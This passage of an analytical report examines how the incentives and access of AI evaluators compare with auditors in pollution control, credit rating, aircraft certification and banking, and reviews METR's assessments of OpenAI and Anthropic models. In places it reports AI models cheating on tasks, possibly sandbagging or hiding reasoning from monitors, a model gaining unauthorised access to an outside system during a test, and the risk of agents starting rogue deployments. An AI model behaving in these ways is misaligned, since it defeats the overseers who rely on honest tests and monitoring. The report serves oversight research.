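The auditors in these experiments were all made to investigate. Software kept prompting the AuditBench agent until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and a fixed procedure trained the probes. The sandbagging team had a time limit, but it was assigned to find the models that were sandbagging. None of the experiments compared auditors with different rewards, so they show what an auditor can find when it tries. An evaluator on a flat fee might find less. The AuditBench agent neglected some of its tools, which shows that even an auditor told to search can leave good evidence unused.

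The experiments also provide little evidence about outside-the-box access, although Casper and colleagues considered it as important as access to the model's internals. The training data in the hidden-objective game is the closest thing to a company record, but auditors received it together with the weights. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Its tests became harder to distinguish from real use, and their realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. These materials help an auditor build a better test, but they don't reveal what the developer already knows about the model's faults.

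In one AuditBench condition, agents could read summaries of another automated auditor's conversations with the model, much as evaluators might read a developer's findings. Their overall success rate was 30.9%, compared with 35.5% for agents that started without summaries. Agents with summaries were better at noticing that a model agreed with users who were wrong, finding this in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But they questioned the model only about a third as often, and found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs instead of 60. People may respond differently, and a real company's reports might cover the important faults better. Still, the result is a reason to let evaluators do some of their own testing before they read the developer's conclusions.

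None of the experiments let an auditor interview a developer's staff or search its incident logs, so they can't show how much an auditor gains from information such as the incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI reported to METR.

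## Evidence from auditors and inspectors in other industries

The experiments above can't show what makes an auditor want to look for faults. Other industries have changed who pays their auditors, what companies must share with them, and how long they stay. Economists have measured some of the effects, and the best evidence comes from pollution control in India.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

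Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification for an inaccurate report.

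*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all thought the audits were unreliable. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

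The researchers ran a two-year trial with the regulator, covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half stayed in the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.

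In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Near the end, the same engineers re-checked a sample of plants in the old system too, so that the researchers could compare the two systems.

| | Old system | New system |
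|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors put at 75–100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that re-checks put in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often audits than re-checks found a pollutant within its limit | 28.8 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |
| How far audit readings were below re-checks, on average | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

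The last two rows cover all eight pollutants. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The false readings clustered just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention from the regulator than a wide one. The new system removed about 80% of the false passes.

The difference can't be due to the new system having better auditors, because some firms worked in both systems at once. These firms reported a pollutant within its limit 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. Comparing their readings with re-checks gave an estimate similar in size to the overall one but less certain ($p = 0.12$).

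About six months after the last audit, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the gap, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. These plants also had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over. Honest reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them.

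The trial can't show which part of the reform had the most effect, because every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and re-checks together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubt that some would work alone. An auditor paid a higher fee without re-checks could keep the extra money, and one that the plant could still dismiss would benefit from a reputation for leniency.

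Pay for accuracy started a year later, so there is some separate evidence about its effect. Reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old one, just as the second year began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had also reassigned auditors among the plants and shown them how their first-year readings scored for accuracy. There is weaker evidence that re-checks mattered by themselves. Audit firms that had recently had a plant re-checked reported more accurately at plants in the old system, where they hadn't previously expected re-checks.

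*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a second experiment in Gujarat by the same four researchers. They doubled the rate at which the regulator's own staff inspected some plants, and chose the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than inspections the staff chose themselves, which suggests that the staff knew things about the plants that a random schedule did not use. An evaluator of AI systems could likewise lose a lot if it replaced its own judgement about where to look with a fixed list of tests.

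The hardest part of the Gujarat reform to copy in AI is the re-check. Two engineers can sample the same chimney ten days apart with the same equipment, and if their readings differ a lot, one of them has probably made a mistake or lied. AI has no agreed instrument for measuring how dangerous a model is. A second evaluator could catch invented results by re-running the first one's tests, but might miss the same dangers. The Gujarat auditors also knew how to do the job already, but lacked a reason to do it. An AI evaluator may need months to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in complex settings may need assignments longer than a year.

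Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to have formal accreditation, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and new payment models that make auditors depend less on the companies they audit. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence for the last two, at least as part of a package. It is less encouraging about accreditation, because the old system already had certification rules and they did little when nobody checked the auditors' readings.

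### Access without payment: Rule 17g-5

Since 2010, a United States rule has given rating agencies free access to each other's evidence. If access were enough to make outsiders investigate, the rule should have produced many second opinions.

A bank that creates a structured security, an investment backed by a pool of loans such as mortgages, usually hires a rating agency to judge how likely the security is to repay investors. The agency has a reason to be generous, because the bank may bring it more deals. Before 2010, other agencies could rarely check its work, because they didn't have the information it had used.

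The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) changed its Rule 17g-5 to fix this, and explained why in the Federal Register (2009). A hired agency now has to tell other registered agencies which deals it is working on. It also has to get the issuer to promise in writing to post everything it gives the agency on a password-protected website at the same time. Other agencies can then publish "unsolicited" ratings, which the issuer hasn't paid for. The SEC hoped a hired agency would find it easier to resist pressure if a competitor could expose an inflated rating.

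To get access, a rating agency must send the SEC a certificate every year, promising to keep the information confidential and use it only to determine or monitor ratings. The agency also promises to rate at least 10% of the securities it looks at if it looks at ten or more in a year. It can therefore look at nine without rating any, but if it looks at a tenth, it has to produce a full rating. The SEC wanted to keep out agencies that sought the information for other purposes, without forcing any agency to rate products it didn't understand.

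Hardly anyone seems to have used this access to publish a rating. Three trade groups, CREFC, MBA and SIFMA, told the SEC in their *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Rule 17g-5 under the Exchange Act* (2025) that they knew of no unsolicited rating under the rule in 15 years. The groups want the SEC to abolish the posting duty and represent companies that pay to maintain the websites, and their experience is mainly in commercial property. But Kane had already said in *The SEC's Office of Credit Ratings and NRSRO Regulation* (2020) that the SEC had received comment suggesting that the programme wasn't meeting its goals, and had told its staff to evaluate it. Intralinks, which sells document-sharing software, claims in the blog post *Will 10 Years of Scrutiny and COVID-19 Market Fallout Affect Rule 17g-5?* that the SEC itself couldn't identify a single unsolicited rating in the first ten years.

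The simplest explanation is that rating a security is expensive and nobody pays for an unsolicited rating. In commercial property deals, for example, Intralinks says an agency may need to visit up to 65% of the buildings. Demand also seems to have been low. CREFC, MBA and SIFMA say that, to their knowledge, no investor had asked an outside agency for a competing rating on an existing deal.

Outside agencies also had narrower access than the hired agency. One agency had asked for the right to question issuers, but the SEC refused, saying in the Federal Register that this went beyond the scope of the rule. An outside agency could therefore read the documents but couldn't insist that anyone explain what was unclear in them.

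Agencies did publish cheaper forms of criticism. Private Banker International, describing the SEC's annual report for 2013, mentions unsolicited commentary on ratings. A commentary can point out a weakness in a competitor's rating without a full analysis. But the certificate allows agencies to use the posted information only for ratings, and Kane asked whether the SEC should also let them use it for commentaries. This restriction may have discouraged the kind of second opinion that agencies were most willing to give for free.

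The information appears to have reached the agencies entitled to it. A Fitch executive quoted in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics* (2013) said that all the agencies were getting the same information and none had an advantage any more. Equal access probably mattered most to agencies that issuers had hired for the same deal.

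I think Rule 17g-5 is the best available test of access without payment, though an imperfect one. Unpaid agencies apparently didn't produce ratings from the posted documents, although paid agencies with the same documents did. But the paid agencies could also ask questions, and the SEC didn't exempt any group of deals for comparison. The rule might also have kept hired agencies honest because a competitor could have checked their work, though that threat would have become less convincing each year that nobody did.

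CREFC, MBA and SIFMA also complain that the rule made issuers and agencies talk less. Because issuers must post whatever they tell a hired agency, including what they say aloud, they often write instead of talking, which is slower. The SEC had expected some of this and thought written records would be better. In AI, a developer that had to share every answer with all evaluators might become more careful about what it told any of them.

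The result may not carry over to evaluators that care about more than money. Some AI evaluators are non-profits with charitable funding, and they might well use access that a rating agency, as a business, would ignore. Investors also eventually find out which securities failed to pay, and AI evaluations lack a similar check. If commercial rating agencies wouldn't do unpaid work even when later events could show that their ratings were right, commercial AI evaluators seem unlikely to.

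### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification is close to the opposite of outside evaluation, because the people checking a product work for its manufacturer, which pays them a salary and gives them full access. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets companies such as Boeing appoint employees to approve designs on the agency's behalf, because the manufacturers have far more engineers than the FAA and their employees know the aircraft better.

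Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS to make the new model handle like older 737s. Originally, MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, and only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on a single sensor to detect that the nose was too high.

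Parts of the FAA didn't know about this change. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing hadn't submitted certification documents describing it. The FAA's flight-test staff knew, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they didn't. The training officials agreed to leave MCAS out of their report on pilot training. In 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived these officials about the software. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.

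The FAA had also delegated more of the work to Boeing as the project went on. According to the inspector general, it initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The official reviews disagreed about how much to blame delegation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel found that information about the software was scattered across documents, and saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees acting for the FAA. The House transportation committee's investigation, published in 2020, was harsher. It described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the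 employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

The committee also published an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the responding employees who did this work said they had experienced undue pressure. But a separate committee, appointed by the Secretary of Transportation, concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and that the FAA should keep it, with improvements. Aviation's long safety record under delegation supports that view. The crashes aren't enough to determine whether delegation works, because they don't show how often company employees had caught problems that the FAA would have missed.

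The MCAS case shows that having informed people in the right place isn't enough if they have little reason to pass on what they know. Boeing's employees had the kind of access that embedded AI evaluators want, but Boeing controlled their careers. Brundage and colleagues warn against companies "grading their own homework", and this case is a good example of the danger. But outsiders without the same access might not have done better. Some FAA officials, who were outsiders, approved the aircraft without knowing how its software worked.

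Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and that the conclusions lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. Such a rule might have forced a new review when MCAS became more powerful. But somebody would have had to report the change, and the people best placed to do so worked for Boeing. AI developers change their models and safeguards much more often than Boeing changed its software, so evaluators would need a way to detect changes themselves.

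After a plane crash, investigators can usually recover the flight recorders and work out what failed. An AI system might contribute to a cyberattack or a bad decision without leaving such a clear record. The 737 MAX is an optimistic comparison in this respect, because the truth about MCAS did come out, though only after two crashes.

### Examiners inside banks

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators with bank examiners, some of whom work full time at the largest banks. Researchers can't assign examiners to banks at random, so they look for events that changed supervision for reasons unrelated to the banks' behaviour.

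*Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that after a US bank regulator closed some of its local offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, relied more on debt and became more likely to fail than similar banks nearby. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found a similar effect after a regulator moved an office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983 and lost most of the office's experienced staff. The savings institutions the office supervised grew faster, made riskier loans and failed more often.

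On-site inspections can also change how a bank lends. In *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (2023), Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues found that after inspectors examined a Portuguese bank's loans, the bank was 20% less likely to refinance a "zombie" firm, one that survives only because its lender won't admit that the loan has gone bad.

These studies suggest that examiners who are close to a bank and have time to learn about it do useful work. But they compare more supervision with less, so they don't show whether an individual examiner becomes too friendly with a bank after several years there.

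Some evidence suggests that inspectors who are closer to the firms they inspect are more lenient. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used a rule that has federal and state examiners take turns at the same American banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Since the schedule didn't depend on the banks' condition, the difference came from the examiners. The paper suggests that state examiners' concern for the local economy, and to some extent their lack of resources, explain the difference better than capture by local banks, though capture remains possible. It found no sign that state examiners were lenient in the hope of getting jobs in banking.

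David Beim, a finance professor, found more direct signs of capture in a 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. When he interviewed its staff about what had gone wrong before the financial crisis, some described a culture that discouraged disagreement and deferred to the banks, and one said that examiners began to show signs of capture within weeks of starting. This is useful testimony from people who did the job, but Beim had no comparison group and the staff were looking back on a failure.

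Examiners inside a bank can also miss what it doesn't show them. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least \$6.2 billion on credit derivatives, although dozens of examiners worked there. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the bank had left the portfolio's performance out of its reports to its main regulator, and hadn't told the regulator when the portfolio grew more than tenfold in 2011. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found in 2014 that New York Fed staff had identified risks in the office responsible for the losses and planned to examine it, but never did. The team then lost much of its knowledge about that office in a 2011 reorganisation.

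The evidence is mixed on how long examiners should stay at the same bank. A new team may not know what concerned the last one, but examiners who stay may become complacent. Either way, bank examiners have a large advantage over embedded AI evaluators. They have a legal right to a bank's records and the bank can't ask them to leave, while an AI evaluator's access usually depends on an agreement with the developer. Bad loans also eventually show up in a bank's accounts, so regulators have a chance to learn which examiners were right.

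### How long an auditor should stay

Financial auditing has much more data on this question. Auditors learn a client's business over several years, but the economic theory of auditor dependence predicts that the value of keeping the client will then discourage them from reporting problems. Studies disagree about whether this effect is larger than the benefit of knowing the business better.

New auditors often seem to do worse. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002), in *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, found that American companies' accounts were less reliable when the auditor had been there for two or three years than when it had been there for four to eight. They found no decline in reliability after nine years or more. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraud was more likely in an auditor's first three years,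 but did not find it more likely when the auditor had stayed for a long time.

Companies choose when to change auditors, though, and a company in trouble may switch because its old auditor objected to something. New auditors would then look bad partly because they have worse clients. These studies also often infer audit quality from unusual patterns in the accounts, since nobody knows what the auditor should have found.

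*Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* (Singer and Zhang, 2018) avoids part of this problem by studying accounts that later proved wrong. Errors took longer to come to light when the auditor had worked with the company longer. This fits the idea that a long-serving auditor stops questioning its own earlier judgements.

Mandatory rotation gives cleaner evidence, because the company doesn't choose the timing. Italy made listed companies change audit firms every nine years. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that new audit firms spent about 17% more hours than usual in their first year but charged about 16% less, and raised their fees later. Accounts were less reliable in the first three years after a change than in later years, so the extra hours didn't fully make up for the loss of the old auditor's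 knowledge.

A less disruptive option is to keep the audit firm but replace the partner in charge. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used Chinese data on corrections that auditors required companies to make to their draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the replacement's first year. The departing partner presumably worked harder because a successor would soon look at the same files. But *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) found no decline in quality over a partner's five-year term in the United States, and little benefit from replacing the partner.

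Factory inspections may be a closer comparison for AI safety, since inspectors look for dangerous practices. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, or when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer. Teams with more training and experience reported more violations. The researchers tried to allow for differences between factories, but returning auditors might still have found fewer violations because the factories had fixed them, not because the auditors were lenient.

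The best arrangement for AI may be to keep the same evaluating organisation for several years but change who leads each evaluation. The organisation could keep its notes and tools, and each team would know that another would soon read its work. Rotating leaders is harder than in accounting, because few people can do the work and a developer may be reluctant to reveal its secrets to a new team every year. The accounting evidence also gives no reason to expect a large benefit.

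### Checking the auditors

Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. It would check evaluators' work roughly as the engineers in Gujarat checked auditors' work, but without a reliable measurement to compare it against.

Some countries have refused to let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms, even when those firms audit companies listed in America. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared these firms with foreign firms that the PCAOB could inspect. The firms it could inspect were more likely to report weaknesses in a client's financial controls and to express doubt about whether a client would survive. The countries may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that auditors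 are more willing to report bad news when someone may check their work.

Auditors also have a reason to find out which work an inspector will check. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a \$50 million penalty after the SEC found, among other things, that staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and revised some of the files beforehand. A former PCAOB employee had brought information when he joined the firm. The case supports another of Brundage and colleagues' recommendations, a waiting period for people moving between industry and auditing roles. An AI inspectorate might not need to keep its sample secret, because evaluators carry out so few major evaluations each year that it could check all of them. But it would need access to the same models and records as the evaluators, so developers would have to trust one more organisation with their secrets.

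## Reviews by evaluators working from outside the developer

AI has no equivalent of the PCAOB, so outsiders learn how evaluators and developers deal with each other mainly from what the evaluators publish. METR has described its arrangements since 2023 in enough detail to show what each company gave it and what it had to accept without verifying.

METR took part in everything it describes. Its accounts are good evidence that particular events happened, such as a company correcting an answer after METR questioned it. They are most convincing when METR admits something that makes its own work look weaker. They can't show how many errors METR missed, or whether another evaluator would have found more. They also cover only companies that agreed to take part, and these companies could usually read the text before publication and could often block it.

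### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) when it published its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. It later called the work an informal pilot and said that nobody should consider it an audit of either model. A non-disclosure agreement covered all of the work. METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and the companies had not formally agreed to consider its findings when deciding on a release.

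METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI gave it several early versions of GPT-4 but not the released version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. METR also couldn't train the model further. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that METR would need to test the final version, and do its own training, before it could reliably judge what the released model could do.

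METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Money was therefore not the main source of its dependence on developers.

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI about what it couldn't see by sending an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm, much like those it later listed for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also had some evidence that required less trust in OpenAI. It used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which uncovered many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

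METR couldn't check OpenAI's answers, but they still had some value, because a company takes a greater risk by denying a problem in writing than by saying nothing about it. The value of a denial depends on the exact question, however. Lucas Sato, replying for METR to a question on the forum LessWrong, said that the omissions from the public report included the checklist's specific language and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. Without the checklist's language, readers still couldn't judge whether OpenAI had confirmed a broad assumption or a narrow one.

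### Anthropic's pilot sabotage report

Later in 2025 METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's job was to criticise Anthropic's argument, which is easier than building an independent case but lets the developer choose most of the evidence.

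METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about two months of exchanges with Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by its own stress-testing team, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 had not reached a certain level of autonomy. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research about what Apollo had seen in an early version of Opus 4.

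METR sent Anthropic a checklist too, and this time published the wording but not the answers. The table lists some of the assumptions and how METR could have gone wrong if they were false.

| What METR wanted to assume | Possible mistake if the assumption was false |
|---|---|
| No training had silently reduced a relevant ability | Underestimating what the model could be made to do |
| Anthropic had no undisclosed innovation, such as a scratchpad shared between many copies of the model | Testing a weaker system than the one Anthropic had |
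| The model did little computation between the words it wrote | Missing plans that never appeared in its written reasoning |
| Anthropic had not altered the written reasoning or trained it directly to look acceptable | Treating innocent-looking reasoning as a sign of innocence |
| Nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose during training, and monitoring would have detected it | Mistaking deliberate failure for inability |
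| METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside Anthropic | Blaming the model for the limits of METR's own tests |

METR tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and allowed METR to contact them and other staff privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account was not substantially inconsistent with the company's. A single interview would probably miss a false answer that only a few people in the company could recognise. METR had also asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers. This might catch more mistakes if employees who noticed one were willing to speak up.

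The most useful follow-up question was about training. Anthropic had initially answered that it put only negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR said afterwards that its questions had helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications. Anthropic's first answer was apparently an honest mistake, so an evaluator who only recorded what the company believed would have repeated it.

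The correction was directly relevant to one of Anthropic's main arguments, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that the pressure could have taught the model to hide simple misaligned reasoning, and that Anthropic might therefore be overconfident about its monitoring. METR still agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

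Other answers were harder to test. Anthropic estimated how much the effective compute behind its models (the amount of computation combined with improvements in algorithms) had grown. A modest increase would make a dramatic jump in ability less likely. Anthropic explained more of its method when METR asked, but METR couldn't verify the estimate. METR also considered using its own transcripts of models misbehaving to test Anthropic's monitors. It dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the transcripts didn't match what the monitors were meant to detect. The reason was sensible, but it meant that Anthropic influenced which tests its reviewer ran.

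Anthropic could review METR's text before publication but changed nothing. Anthropic also asked METR to comment on the passages it planned to remove from its own report, which gave readers an independent opinion on text they would not see. METR thought the removals were reasonable but recommended that Anthropic describe some of the missing evidence on the differences between its models, and Anthropic did so.

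An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had already improved its report in response to many of METR's original objections.

METR warned that it had relied on Anthropic's good faith for many claims, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. The correction about training depended on that good faith, because Anthropic had to search for evidence against its own argument and then hand it over. A less honest company could have repeated its first answer, and METR probably could not have disproved it.

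### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic shared a similar report on a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, and Anthropic revised the report in response. In March METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one for the original report and one for the revised report. METR listed the two significant issues and six minor ones that the revisions had removed.

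METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) marks several objections as resolved by private correspondence, so readers can't easily follow why METR dropped them. For example, METR had wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. METR withdrew this objection after Anthropic told it something about the cause that wasn't made public.

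In another case, METR was worried that some of Anthropic's training environments might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic had used an AI system to scan the environments for such incentives, and told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Staff had then done a basic check of those environments, which looked no more worrying than the rest. METR reduced its objection from significant to minor.

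Private information didn't always make METR more confident. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and probably overstated this ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

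Some of METR's best criticism needed no special access. In one case, METR compared two Anthropic documents, which anyone could have done, though few people had as much reason to. Anthropic's report stated that none of 16 employees surveyed believed Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to Anthropic's public documentation, three of them had originally thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after someone at Anthropic followed up with them. METR pointed out that the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

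METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about one of the four main supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought the model could probably recognise many of the artificial scenarios it was tested in. It also said it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. An evaluator asked to approve a model before release would not have this evidence.

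Later events showed that a record of incidents can be incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test in January 2026. The model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic missed the transcripts when it first searched for such incidents, and came across them in August while assembling material to share with METR.

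The incident happened before the public release, so METR's statement in March was accurate, and METR might have reached the same conclusion if it had known about the incident. But nobody had found it yet, and METR had advised Anthropic in October 2025 to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents. After finding this one, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. As with the training question, Anthropic learned something about its own model because it was preparing to show something to an outsider.

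The terms of the March review let Anthropic veto it entirely. Anthropic asked for one redaction, and METR reworded a minor point about the model's training to reveal less. METR was free throughout to say that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if it never appeared. This protection is useful, and it disadvantages a developer only if the developer wants to suppress a review.

METR was harsher in May, reviewing a different argument by Anthropic. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or its less capable models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked that AI could substantially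 speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, well before fully automating it.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risks from automated R&D with Opus 4.6, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's original evidence. It based its agreement on what had become known since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Anthropic planned to change the report, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drops the complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence but keeps the point about faster research.

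The May review is the clearest sign in this series that METR would criticise a company it depends on for access. It is a weaker test because METR still endorsed the overall conclusion. None of these reviews shows what would happen if METR told a company that one of its released models was too dangerous.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, also published in May 2026, was broader than any of these reviews. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR assessed their internal use of AI rather than a particular model. It wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

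METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals and did not tie it to product launches, so it avoids the short deadlines evaluators face before a release. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. Access to the models let METR test some of the companies' claims about their abilities, but it had fewer ways to check claims about monitoring. It had some independent evidence about Anthropic's monitoring from a separate project, in which a METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company trying to defeat its monitors (METR, 2026). There was no equivalent project at the other three companies.

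METR organised the evidence around whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly did, at least on a small scale. They lacked the means to make such a deployment highly robust against attempts to detect it and shut it down, but METR expected this to change substantially within months.

The companies were unlikely to publicize this conclusion themselves, but they had no right to stop METR from publishing it. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. As a courtesy, METR showed the companies a draft a week before publication. It made small corrections and added some information in response, but didn't ask for their approval.

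The arrangement was a meaningful improvement on earlier ones, as METR said. But although companies couldn't veto METR's text, they still had considerable influence over it because they controlled the evidence. They could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, so METR could publish a conclusion without the facts behind it, and readers would have to take its word. METR mentioned these changes only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that this was a subjective judgement, and that some interesting details supporting its main claims were left out without any note.

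#### The right to leave silently

Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could also withdraw from the pilot without an announcement. Four companies finished, but readers can't tell from the report whether a fifth started and then left.

Undisclosed withdrawals could make alarming findings seem less common than they are. Suppose that 20 out of 100 companies would receive alarming findings, and that half of those 20 would withdraw. Ten of the remaining 90 companies would then have alarming findings. A reader who assumed that the remaining companies were typical would put the share at 11%, when it was really 20%. There is no evidence that any company withdrew from METR's pilot, but the terms would have hidden any withdrawal.

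The option to withdraw quietly could influence the result even if no company used it. While a company was deciding what METR could disclose, METR had to consider that it might lose everything the company had provided if it pushed too hard. But without that option, companies might have refused to join a first attempt. People would treat a public withdrawal as bad news, and a nervous company could avoid that by never starting. METR could have reduced the problem by publishing only the number of companies that began the process, not their names, although with so few companies at the frontier, people might have guessed which ones they were.

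#### Keeping good relations

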